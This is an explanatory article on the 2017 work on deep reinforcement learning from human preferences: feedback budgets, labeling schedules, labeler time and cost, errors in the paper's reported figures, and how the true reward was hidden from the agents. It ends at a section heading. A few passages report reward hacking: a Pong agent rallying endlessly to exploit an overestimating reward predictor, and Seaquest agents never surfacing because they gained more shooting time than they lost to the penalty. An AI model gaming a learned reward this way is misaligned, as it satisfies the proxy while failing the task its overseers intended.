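# How much human feedback the first deep reinforcement learning from preferences experiments used

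## What did the 2017 experiments try to show, and how did they work?

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an agent on people's judgments of its behavior instead of on a score. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such picks to predict which behavior the person favors, and the agent learns to do whatever that network rates highly. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind presented this version of the method in June 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The paper became known for how little feedback the training took: about 700 comparisons for a robot task, 5,500 for an Atari game, and under an hour of a person's time to teach a robot to do backflips.

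To see what those figures count, it helps to start with ordinary reinforcement learning, where nobody gives any feedback at all.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, a program that controls a robot or plays a game, acts in an environment over a long series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action, such as a push of the joystick. The environment also returns a number called the reward, which might be points in a game or forward speed for a robot. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in *deep* reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts that network to increase the sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. In the 2017 Atari experiments, a reward 100 steps away counted about 37% as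 much as an immediate one.

All this assumes that someone can write down the reward. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. But Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and they warn that an agent trained on a rough approximation will often maximize the approximation without doing the task. If a person can demonstrate the task, an agent can copy them or infer a reward from what they did. People cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and looks nothing like theirs, but they can still recognize good movement. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

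Deep reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to reward every step. The Atari agents in these experiments each trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Scoring every step of one run in real time would take a person 116 days at eight hours a day. Even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They designed their experiments to show that this was possible with non-expert labelers, on tasks as hard as those other researchers were then solving with a true score.

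### What earlier work had done

Learning from preferences predates 2017. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an agent demonstrated complete attempts at a task, and an expert ranked each new attempt against the best so far. About 15 rankings were enough for two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, though a simple rule stood in for the expert in both. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) allowed for human mistakes and needed between 2 and 30 rankings on a handful of similarly small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and riding a simulated bicycle.

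A complete attempt could run to 1,000 steps on the car problem and 30,000 on the bicycle. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole attempts would take a person about ten times as long per answer as comparing their own clips of one to two seconds. So they could collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human hours.

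Short clips were a departure from Akrour's work, but they were not new. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already asked for judgments on "trajectory snippets" in their 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their setting was easier in two ways. Both snippets in a pair began from the same state, which requires a simulator that can be set to any chosen state, and a program made the judgments. The 2017 clips generally begin from different states, so a labeler may have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one flat on its back. The larger novelty in 2017 was scale. The earlier methods used simple linear models over a modest set of features, while the new one used neural networks for both the behavior and the reward.

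### Three processes at once

Training maintains two networks, a policy and a reward predictor. The reward predictor takes an observation and an action, or on Atari the last four screens, and returns a number to use in place of the hidden reward. Three processes run in parallel, and none waits for the others to finish.

In one, the policy acts in the environment and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it, with every reward coming from the predictor instead of a real score. The predictor keeps changing, so the same behavior can earn a different reward later. The researchers therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly and had already worked with changing rewards.

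Meanwhile a second process cuts clips from the agent's behavior and sends them in pairs to a judge. To find informative pairs, the researchers trained three predictors, each on a different random sample of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs "a crude approximation", and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The policy's reward is the average of the three predictors' outputs, after rescaling.

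The third process fits the predictors to the answers collected so far. On Atari it uses only the latest 3,000, so that answers about the agent's current behavior carry enough weight. The updated predictors then go back to the first process.

People have to keep judging clips while the agent learns, because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the same experiments, describes what happened when feedback stopped too soon. The predictor's estimates in unfamiliar situations were unreliable and sometimes far too high, and the policy learned behavior that led to high estimates. In Pong, one agent settled into knocking the ball back and forth endlessly without trying to win the point.

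### From choices to a reward

A judge can answer that the left clip is better, that the right clip is better, that the two are tied, or that the judge can't tell. Training discards the "can't tell" answers and uses the rest to assign a numerical reward to each step.

Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips and $\hat r$ for the predicted reward. For each clip, add up the predicted rewards of all its steps, and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The probability that the judge prefers the first clip is then taken to be

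$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

This is a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities, and the underlying model comes from 1952 work by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. In the related Elo system used in chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Similarly, the gap between two clips' predicted rewards gives the odds of a judge choosing one over the other.

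Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72, and the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that the judge will choose the first clip.

The judge then answers, and a loss function measures how badly the forecast did:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, m \log \hat P + (1 - m) \log (1 - \hat P) \,\right]$$

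The sum runs over all the comparisons in the database. For each one, $\hat P$ is the probability from the formula above that the judge prefers the first clip, and $m$ records the judge's answer. It is 1 if the judge chose the first clip, 0 if the judge chose the second, and one half for a tie. The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the predictor gave a high probability to the judge's choices. In the example, the comparison adds about 0.31 to the loss if the judge picks the first clip and 1.31 if the judge picks the second. Training changes the predictor's parameters to reduce the loss. If the judge picked the second clip, this means lowering the predicted rewards for what happened in the first clip and raising them for what happened in the second.

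A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip decided the judge's choice, because the judge assesses each clip as a whole. A clip covers 25 steps in Atari and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks. The network therefore needs many comparisons to learn that, for example, clips in which an enemy ship explodes tend to win. The number of comparisons can still be far smaller than the number of steps, because the network generalizes from the clips a judge saw to the much larger amount of behavior that nobody watched.

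Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward. The two clips have the same length, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and leaves the probability unchanged. To deal with this, the researchers shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread before passing them to the policy.

People also make mistakes, and the plain formula handles them badly. If one clip's total is 10 and the other's is 0, the formula gives the better clip a probability of 0.99995, which leaves almost no room for error by the judge. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. The probability becomes 0.9 times the old value plus 0.05. For a close pair the change is small, and the 0.73 of the example becomes about 0.71. For the lopsided pair the probability drops to 0.95,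 and the loss from one wrong answer drops from about 10 to about 3, so a single mistake distorts the predictor less. The 10% is a modeling assumption, not a measurement of how often labelers erred.

The experiments asked people to compare clips rather than score each one because the researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The researchers also ran a version in which the predictor learned from each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact totals, probably because reward sizes vary a great deal, which makes the totals hard to fit. On Atari, where the experiments reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

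### Robots, games and two kinds of judge

The experiments used two established test beds, the MuJoCo physics simulator and Atari games. The eight MuJoCo tasks were balancing a single pendulum, balancing a double pendulum, reaching for a target with a robot arm, and moving five different simulated bodies (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant). The experiments trained policies for these tasks with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The seven Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For these, the experiments used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains an estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation alongside the policy, and reinforces actions that turn out better than expected.

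These tasks all have a true reward, which the researchers tried to hide. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal, so they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. They also dropped the standard penalty for using large forces at the joints, because forces aren't visible in a video. The true reward on the robot tasks therefore differs slightly from the one in the usual benchmark.

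A human label is a comparison answered by a person, usually a paid contractor who knew nothing about the algorithm. On two of the robot tasks, a member of the research team did the labeling. The contractors got a sentence or two about each task and a general instruction to choose the clip in which "better things happen". For Hopper, they were told to judge the robot mainly on how well it moved to the right and to use height as the tiebreaker. Before labeling a game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a clip of a second or two makes little sense to someone who has never seen the game.

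A synthetic label is a comparison answered by a program, which the paper calls an oracle. The oracle immediately chooses the clip with the higher true reward, or records a tie if the rewards are equal. A run on synthetic labels therefore shows how many comparisons the algorithm needs when every answer agrees with the true reward, but not how people will answer. People can be worse judges than the oracle, but they are occasionally better, because a person may credit progress toward a goal that the game's score ignores until the goal is reached.

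For comparison, the researchers also trained agents in the ordinary way, on the true reward at every step. Their stated aim was to do "nearly as well" as these runs with far less information. On the robot tasks and the games, they could check this by adding up the true reward each agent collected. The backflip had no true reward, so the researchers described the goal in words, judged the clips themselves, and published videos of the result.

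## How many comparisons did each experiment use, and when were they collected?

In the 2017 experiments, a feedback budget is the number of comparisons one agent received while learning one task. The well-known figure of 700 is therefore the budget for one simulated robot learning one task once. Christiano and colleagues report a single run per task with human labels. With synthetic labels, they average five runs on each robot task and three on each game, and each run received the full budget.

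| Experiment | Who answered | Comparisons per run | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | People | 700 | 1 |
| Eight robot tasks | Program | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 5 |
| Seven Atari games | People | 5,500 | 1 |
| Seven Atari games | Program | 3,300, 5,500 and probably a larger budget | 3 |
| Backflip (Hopper) | Researchers | 900 | not stated |
| Moving forward on one leg (Cheetah) | Researchers | 800 | not stated |
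| Keeping level with other cars (Enduro) | Researchers | about 1,300 | not stated |
| Ablations on the robot tasks | Program | 700 | 5 |
| Ablations on the Atari games | Program | 5,500, or 5,000 if all came at the start | 3 (2 for one curve) |

The last two rows cover ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of the method to see how much it contributed. For example, one variant used a single predictor instead of three, and another picked clip pairs at random. The variant that learned from each clip's exact total reward is listed with the same budget, but its labels are totals, not comparisons. The 5,000 figure is for the variant that gathered all its labels at the beginning of training. Christiano and colleagues give no reason for the difference. This variant did badly on Atari, where it also had 9% less feedback than the full method.

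If every human run on the scored tasks used its whole budget, labelers answered 5,600 comparisons for the eight robot tasks and 38,500 for the seven games, or 44,100 in all. The budgets exclude any feedback used to develop the method. Christiano and colleagues mention early experiments that showed which refinements helped, such as using several predictors, but they don't report how many labels those experiments used.

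Each comparison in the Atari experiments involves two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. This agrees with the paper's claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

### The error in the Atari budgets

The synthetic budgets for Atari in the table contradict a sentence in the paper. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they compared the human runs of 5,500 comparisons with runs on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, but those are the robot budgets. Apart from the figure number and the human budget, the sentence matches the one that introduces the robot results word for word, so the most likely explanation is that someone copied it and forgot to change the synthetic numbers. The conference version also has this mistake.

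The same passage shows that the numbers are wrong. It says that on BeamRider and Pong, training with synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary training "even with only 3,300 such labels". The researchers later compare the human runs with synthetic runs that had the same number of labels and others that had 40% fewer, and 40% fewer than 5,500 is 3,300. If the largest synthetic budget had been 1,400, the closest comparison would have been with runs that had about 75% fewer labels.

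A later paper, which shares several authors with the 2017 one, confirms both figures. In an appendix, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reprints the 2017 scores for six of the seven games, with one column for 5,500 labels and one for 3,300. It doesn't state whether the labels came from people or were synthetic, meaning supplied by a program, but both columns are almost certainly from the synthetic runs. The score for the driving game Enduro is 0 in both columns, and in 2017 the agents trained on synthetic labels struggled on Enduro, while the agent trained on human labels did better than ordinary training.

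There was probably a third, larger budget. Ibarz and colleagues' table lists a Breakout score of 20 at both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, but Christiano and colleagues wrote that synthetic feedback on Breakout reached 20, "or 50 with enough labels". If 5,500 labels gave a score of 20, the 50 must have taken more, but the 2017 paper doesn't give the number.

The smallest Atari budget that the evidence supports is more than nine times the 350 comparisons that a literal reading of the sentence suggests.

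### The label schedule

The researchers collected the comparisons unevenly over training. They gathered an opening batch before the policy had learned anything, using clips of it acting with its random initial settings. This batch was 175 of 700 comparisons (25%) on the robot tasks and 500 of 5,500 (about 9%) on Atari. The Atari predictors then made 200 passes over the batch before the policy began to train, because a policy that starts by training on the output of an untrained predictor may learn something bad that it can't later unlearn.

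After that, the rate of labeling fell as training went on. If $T$ is the amount of training so far, the rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000} \ \text{ on the robot tasks, and } \ \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000} \ \text{ on Atari.}$$

The constant sets how quickly the rate drops. On a robot task, the rate halves by the time $T$ reaches 2 million and falls to a quarter of its initial value by 6 million. On Atari, it reaches these levels at 5 million and 15 million. Christiano and colleagues describe this schedule as a compromise between collecting labels early, so that the predictor is good from the start, and saving some for later, so that it keeps up as the agent improves and reaches new situations.

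"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also says that the rate at which people answer queries falls by about half each time the number of training steps doubles. That holds only late in training. On Atari, the rate drops by 44% between 20 and 40 million steps, but by only 14% between 1 and 2 million.

The formula gives a rate, and adding up the rate over time gives the number of labels collected so far. For an Atari run of 50 million steps, 5,000 comparisons remain after the opening 500. Treating the rate as a smooth curve and measuring $T$ in millions of steps, the number of these collected by time $T$ is

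$$L(T) = 5{,}000 \times \frac{\ln(1 + T/5)}{\ln(1 + 50/5)}$$

At $T = 5$ the fraction is $\ln 2 / \ln 11 \approx 0.29$, so about 29% of the 5,000 comparisons, or 1,445, arrive in the first tenth of training. About 8%, or 418, arrive in the last 10 million steps. The rate falls from roughly one comparison every 2,400 steps at the start to one every 26,000 at the end. Half of the comparisons arrive in the first 11.6 million steps, less than a quarter of the run.

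The researchers lowered the Atari rate once every 5 million frames rather than continuously, and they describe it as only "roughly" proportional to the formula. If they set each new rate to the formula's value at that moment, the first 5 million steps would get 34% of the 5,000 comparisons and the last 10 million about 7%, which is the same overall pattern as the formula gives.

### Frames or steps?

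A larger uncertainty is what $T$ counts. Christiano and colleagues describe the schedule generally as depending on the number of "timesteps", but their formulas refer to "T frames". On Atari the two can differ by a factor of four, because the agent makes one decision for every four raw frames. A run of 50 million agent steps is therefore 200 million raw frames. If $T$ counts raw frames, the rate has halved after 1.25 million agent steps, and more of the labeling happens early.

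| Stretch of training (agent steps) | Share of the 5,000 if $T$ counts agent steps | Share if $T$ counts raw frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 million | 29% | 43% |
| 5 to 10 million | 17% | 16% |
| 10 to 20 million | 21% | 17% |
| 20 to 40 million | 25% | 18% |
| 40 to 50 million | 8% | 6% |

$T$ probably counts agent steps. Ibarz and colleagues, who built directly on the 2017 work, used the same formula with the same constant and the same opening batch of 500. They define $T$ as the number of steps taken by the agent, and state that each step is four Atari frames. This doesn't prove what the 2017 code did, but they are unlikely to have kept the constant and changed the unit without saying so.

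For the robots, the timing of the remaining 525 comparisons depends on the length of the run. In a 10-million-step run, for instance, 39% of them would come in the first 2 million steps under the formula. With the opening 175, that is a little over half of the 700 comparisons in the first fifth of training.

The synthetic runs could follow the planned schedule closely because a program answers at once. The human runs followed it only approximately because contractors worked at uneven rates. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and the instructions for the Atari tasks allowed them to start half an hour early or late. Sometimes the server ran out of clips and they had to wait. Training continued in the meantime, so the timing of a labeler's shift affected which stage of the agent's behavior got the most attention. Christiano and colleagues blame the irregular progress of the human-labeled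 Hopper run on one contractor who did not keep to the usual schedule.

### What happens to an answer

Training discards "can't tell" answers but keeps ties. Ties were fairly common in the synthetic Atari runs because two short clips often both score zero in games where points are rare. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of the data and still carried useful information.

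The instructions to contractors suggest that discarded answers were more common on some tasks than on others. For the single pendulum, contractors were told to expect "a lot" of cases they couldn't judge because the pendulum had moved off the side of the screen. For Atari, they were told to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum. It isn't clear whether the budgets include discarded answers, because Christiano and colleagues call the human budget for a robot task "700 queries" in one sentence and "700 labels" in another. A "can't tell" answer uses up a query without producing a label, so a pendulum run of 700 queries may have trained on noticeably fewer than 700 comparisons. The two counts are the same for runs with synthetic labels, because the program that supplied them always gave an answer.

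The remaining answers are reused many times. On Atari, training typically processed one label for every 10 steps the agent took. Over 50 million steps, that makes 5 million label uses, or an average of about 900 for each of 5,500 comparisons. A network trained hundreds of times on the same few thousand examples can overfit, meaning it memorizes them and predicts badly on clips it hasn't been trained on.

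To guard against this, the researchers held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, from the training of each of the three predictors. If a predictor's loss on its held-out comparisons rises too far above its loss on the training data, it is memorizing. The researchers adjusted a penalty on large network weights, which discourages memorizing, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Out of a budget of 700 comparisons, about 440 would train each predictor and the other 260 or so would be used to set its penalty.

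The fraction $1/e$ probably comes from how the researchers sampled the data. Each predictor trains on $n$ random draws from a database of $n$ comparisons, and the same comparison can be drawn more than once. The chance that a particular comparison is never drawn is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which is very close to $1/e$ when $n$ is in the hundreds. The held-out comparisons are therefore most likely the ones that a predictor's draws missed, although Christiano and colleagues don't state this. If so, each of the three predictors holds out a different set, and only about 5% of the comparisons, or some 35 out of 700, are not used to train any of them.

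The Atari experiments also dropped old labels. They used only the latest 3,000, so with a budget of 5,500, the first 2,500 were no longer in use by the end of the run. On the schedule worked out above, with $T$ in agent steps, the number in use reaches 3,000 at about 11.6 million steps. The opening 500 comparisons, collected before the agent had learned anything, are all dropped by about 16 million steps. At the end of training, the oldest comparison still in use dates from about 8 million steps.

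A larger Atari label budget fills the store of 3,000 comparisons much sooner, with comparisons closer to what the agent is currently doing. If a run with 3,300 labels began with the same opening batch of 500 as the 5,500-label run, it would fill the store only at about 37.5 million steps, and 200 judgments of the untrained agent would still be in it at the end of training. By then, the predictors in both runs would be learning from 3,000 comparisons.

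## How much labeler time did the comparisons take, and what did it cost?

Contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to answer each comparison, according to Christiano and colleagues. They give one range for both the robot tasks and the games. Multiplying this range by the comparison budgets gives the labeling time. The last column of the table prices that time at $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

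| Comparisons | At 3 seconds each | At 5 seconds each | Cost at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (one robot task) | 35 minutes | 58 minutes | $4 to $7 |
| 5,500 (one Atari game) | 4.6 hours | 7.6 hours | $33 to $55 |
| 44,100 (all 15 scored tasks, one human run each) | 37 hours | 61 hours | $266 to $444 |

The human labeling behind all the scored results would take one person about 40 to 60 hours if every run used its full budget.

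Labelers needed only a few seconds per comparison because the clips were short and appeared side by side, so they could watch both at once. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds on Atari, which left roughly 1.5 to 3.5 seconds to decide and press a key. The instructions recommended using the arrow keys for speed, with left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell".

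Shorter clips would have saved little of this time. People needed a while to understand what they were seeing in very short clips, and the time per answer grew roughly in line with clip length only for longer ones. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which the time grew this way. The conference version of their paper reports that, in early experiments, cutting clips below one or two seconds did not significantly reduce the time per answer. The predictor also learned more from a longer clip, though less per frame. Clips of one to two seconds were therefore a compromise that made good use of a labeler's time, but neither version of the paper includes the timings behind this choice.

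### Thirty minutes, fifteen minutes and five hours

Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments with human feedback needed "between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time". Both ends of that range are a little low. Answering the 700 comparisons for a robot task in 30 minutes would take 2.6 seconds each, which is faster than the fastest average they report. Answering the 5,500 for an Atari game in five hours would take 3.3 seconds each, which is possible but close to the fast end. At 4 seconds each, the middle of the response times they report, a robot task takes 47 minutes and an Atari game 6.1 hours.

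The introduction gives the range as "fifteen minutes to five hours", with a different lower limit that is hard to defend. At 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, a labeler could make only 180 to 300 comparisons in fifteen minutes, but the smallest budget in any reported human run was 700. Making 700 in that time would take an answer every 1.3 seconds, before a 1.5-second clip had finished playing.

The fifteen minutes may come from the smallest synthetic budget. The robot tasks also had runs with 350 synthetic labels, half the human budget, and half of 30 minutes is 15. If that is the explanation, the figure is the time a person would have needed to make labels that a program made. A pilot run with a small human budget could also explain it, but Christiano and colleagues don't describe one.

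The two versions of the paper also differ on which tasks the range of fifteen minutes to five hours covers. In the arXiv preprint, that much feedback is enough for "most of the original RL tasks", meaning the robot tasks and games with a hidden score, and new behaviors such as the backflip take about an hour. In the conference version, the range covers both the standard tasks and the new behaviors. That makes fifteen minutes look even less plausible, because each new behavior took at least 800 comparisons. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues gave a figure of "as little as 30 minutes", which agrees with the lower limit in the results.

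The three published conference reviews of Christiano and colleagues' paper don't mention any of this. One reviewer described the approach as competitive with learning from the true reward "with relatively little human interaction".

### The price of an Atari run

In a footnote to the preprint, Christiano and colleagues compare the cost of labeling with the cost of computing. They trained their Atari agents on a virtual machine, rented for about $700 a month, with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. A run took about a day, so each run cost about $25 in computing. They estimated that 5,000 labels take roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

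The estimate of five hours for 5,000 labels is reasonable, if slightly low for these experiments. It works out to 3.6 seconds per label, well within the reported range. But the human runs had 5,500 comparisons, which at that speed would take five and a half hours and cost $40. At 5 seconds each, they would cost $55, more than twice as much as the computing.

The minimum wage is also an assumption, since Christiano and colleagues don't report what the contractors earned. At $15 an hour, the footnote's five hours of labor would cost $75, three times the cost of computing. The estimate doesn't include the cost of recruiting and supervising the labelers.

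Christiano and colleagues wrote that "we are already hitting diminishing returns" on further reductions in feedback, because computing cost about as much as non-expert labeling. When the two costs are similar, eliminating labeling can cut the total by only about half, and each further saving on labels matters less. But by the footnote's figures, labeling accounted for $36 of a $61 total, or 59%, so halving the number of labels would still save $18, or 30% of the total. Returns would diminish sharply only after labeling had become the smaller cost.

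The two laboratories' announcements of the work instead emphasized reducing the feedback further. Leike and colleagues wrote that the several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips a person might review would "need to be reduced" before the method could apply to real-world problems. OpenAI also promised to keep working on reducing the feedback. The main text of the conference version omits the footnote and the claim of diminishing returns, but it keeps the sentence just before that claim, which describes a saving of three orders of magnitude in human interaction.

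The comparison of labeling and computing costs also covers only Atari. Labeling for a robot task cost just $4 to $7 at the minimum wage, but the footnote doesn't include a computing cost for robot tasks.

### Time that the totals leave out

Multiplying the number of answers by the seconds per answer gives the time people spent answering, which is less than their total working time. For example, it leaves out the five minutes contractors had to spend playing an Atari game before labeling it. That adds 1% to 2% to the labeling time for a run if one person does all the labeling, and more if several people share the run, since each must play first. Christiano and colleagues mention different contractors labeling the same run.

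Discarded answers could matter more on some tasks, because answering "can't tell" also takes time. If the 700 excludes those answers and they made up one in five of the total, contractors would have answered 875 comparisons, adding 9 to 15 minutes to a job of 35 to 58 minutes.

The largest omission is probably waiting time. Contractors who ran out of clips were told to wait a minute and refresh the page, and to message a researcher if nothing arrived for more than a couple of minutes. Even if clips never ran out, a single labeler following the label schedule would be idle for much of an Atari run. The run lasts about a day, at roughly 580 agent steps per second. If the schedule counts agent steps, the labeler would need to answer about once every 4 seconds at the start of training, which is as fast as an average contractor could work, and about once every 45 seconds by the end.

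In the first tenth of training, which lasts about two and a half hours, a labeler answers 1,445 comparisons, which takes 72 to 120 minutes. In the last fifth, which lasts nearly five hours, the labeler answers 418 comparisons, which takes 21 to 35 minutes. Someone who stayed for the whole run would spend a day at the screen to do about six hours of labeling. Contractors avoided this by working in slots, but their labels then arrived in bursts, which is somewhat worse for training the agent.

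Labeling time can be much shorter than the time a person has to set aside. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from unreliable preferences, reports a test on Hopper, the one-legged robot, in which each person spent about 5 minutes labeling in a session of about 20 minutes. The ratio may not apply to the 2017 experiments, because in the later test training paused while people labeled each batch, and people then waited while the program trained. The 2017 system did not have these pauses.

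Less practiced or less hurried labelers can also take longer than 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. An independent re-implementation, *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took about an hour to collect its first 500 preferences, or about 7 seconds each.

The totals also exclude work that the researchers did. Besides labeling Reacher, Cheetah and all the new behaviors, they wrote the instructions for each task, ran the server and answered contractors' messages. Their early experiments on clip length also took labeling time. Christiano and colleagues give no hours for this work. They also don't report how many contractors took part or how long each one worked, although they thank four by name and mention others. The five-hour figure is best read as the extra labeling time for one more Atari game once someone has built the system, chosen the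 settings and trained the labelers.

### What share of the agent's experience did people judge?

Christiano and colleagues say in the abstract of both versions of their paper that people gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with the environment. This is correct for a scored Atari game, where the clips contain at most 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

In the abstract on the conference's website, Christiano and colleagues give a lower figure, "about 0.1%", and Leike and colleagues likewise wrote that a person has to review only "around 0.1%" of the agent's behavior. An Atari run with human labels doesn't match that figure, because 0.1% of 50 million steps is only 50,000 steps, or 1,000 comparisons, which is less than a fifth of the budget.

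The 0.1% may come from mixing up steps and frames. Dividing the 275,000 steps in the clips by the 200 million raw frames in the run gives 0.14%. Correctly counting frames for both, 1.1 million out of 200 million, gives 0.55% again. The 0.1% might also come from the robot tasks. At 15 to 60 steps a clip, the 700 comparisons there contain 21,000 to 84,000 steps, which would be 0.1% of a run of 21 to 84 million steps and less than 1% of any run longer than about 2 to 8 million. Christiano and colleagues don't explain how they calculated either percentage.

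For some of the new behaviors, people saw more than 1% of the agent's experience. The agent that learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro received about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play. With 25-step clips, people saw up to 65,000 steps, which is 1.6% of the experience if "frames" means agent steps and 6.5% if it means raw frames. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, or about 1.1% of the 70 hours the robot practiced. Neither case contradicts the abstract, in which Christiano and colleagues make the "less than 1%" claim about the tasks with a hidden score. But the share depends heavily on how long the agent trains, and a short run with plenty of feedback can easily exceed 1%, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as a property of the method.

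In their conclusion, Christiano and colleagues wrote that learning a separate reward model can reduce the "interaction complexity" by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", a factor of about 1,000. They don't define the term. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at each of the 50 million steps, so it is natural to compare that number with the amount of feedback a person gave. There are at least three ways to make this comparison for one Atari run.

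| What people provided | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 275,000 steps seen in clips | 50 million steps | 182 times |
| 5,500 answers | 50 million rewards, one per step | 9,091 times |
| 4.6 to 7.6 hours of labeling | 926 hours of play | 121 to 202 times |

The reduction is a little over two orders of magnitude if we count the steps that people saw, and almost four if we count their answers. The claimed reduction of three orders of magnitude matches neither figure, but it does match the "about 0.1%" on the conference's website, since 0.1% is one part in 1,000.

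The two counts differ by a factor of 50 because each answer covers a pair of clips totaling 50 steps. Counting answers makes the method look more efficient than it is, since judging 50 steps takes longer than judging one would. The count also doesn't measure how much information each answer conveys. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and Ibarz and colleagues later put the yield at only "a few hundred bits per hour per human".

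Labeler hours are the relevant measure for anyone deciding whether it is practical to train an agent this way. Watching the whole Atari run in real time would have taken a person 121 to 202 times as many hours as the comparisons did.

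## Which tasks were learned from synthetic labels, and at what budget?

When a program answered every comparison correctly, agents trained on 700 labels came close to ordinary training, which uses the true reward, on all eight robot tasks. On Atari, agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 labels, got near it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and fell short on Space Invaders and Breakout. Both methods did poorly on Enduro.

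These results count as learning from feedback only if the agents could not learn the goal any other way. The standard versions of the tasks reveal the goal in several places, so the researchers altered them.

### Removing other clues to the goal

The documentation for imitation, a later software library for learning rewards, warns against environments that end an attempt early, as several standard robot tasks do when the robot falls over. It says that early endings tend to speed up training, but that someone has to design the ending conditions carefully by hand for each environment. These conditions therefore contain some of the designer's knowledge of the task.

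Ending an attempt when the robot falls can give it a strong clue about the task. Suppose the reward predictor has learned nothing and returns +1 at every step. A robot that falls at once collects almost nothing, while one that stays upright collects up to 200, with later rewards discounted as in the robot experiments. The robot would learn to balance without a single comparison. If the predictor returned −1 instead, the robot would learn to fall as fast as possible. Comparisons can't determine the zero point of the learned reward, so neither behavior would come from the labels. When attempts never end early, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all behavior equally, so the robot gets no such clue.

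Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that applied whenever the robot left a permitted range. The agent never saw the penalty directly, because it affected only which clip the program preferred.

On Atari, the game restarted after it ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over. To the agent, play was one continuous episode. Dying then does it little harm, because a new game begins and it can keep scoring. To make up for this, the program that supplied the labels counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong. Christiano and colleagues don't explain the exception, but a game of Pong ends when either player reaches 21 points, so the ending isn't necessarily a failure.

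This substitute didn't always work. Ibarz and colleagues, who made the same change in 2018, found that their Seaquest agents never learned to bring the submarine up for air. Staying down gave an agent extra time to shoot, and it gained more from that than it lost to the small penalty for ending the game.

The researchers blacked out the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro, because a network could have learned to estimate progress from either of the last two alone. On the robot tasks, they dropped the penalty for large joint forces, which a program could have taken into account but people can't see. This gave the program and the human labelers the same goal.

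It is less clear whether the agents trained on the true reward could tell when they lost a life. The appendix describes Atari agents that get no signal when this happens, but it also lists the standard Atari settings, in which losing a life ends the episode. The standard settings may apply only to training on the true reward. If so, the agents that learned from labels lacked this information, which would put them at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

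### The robot tasks

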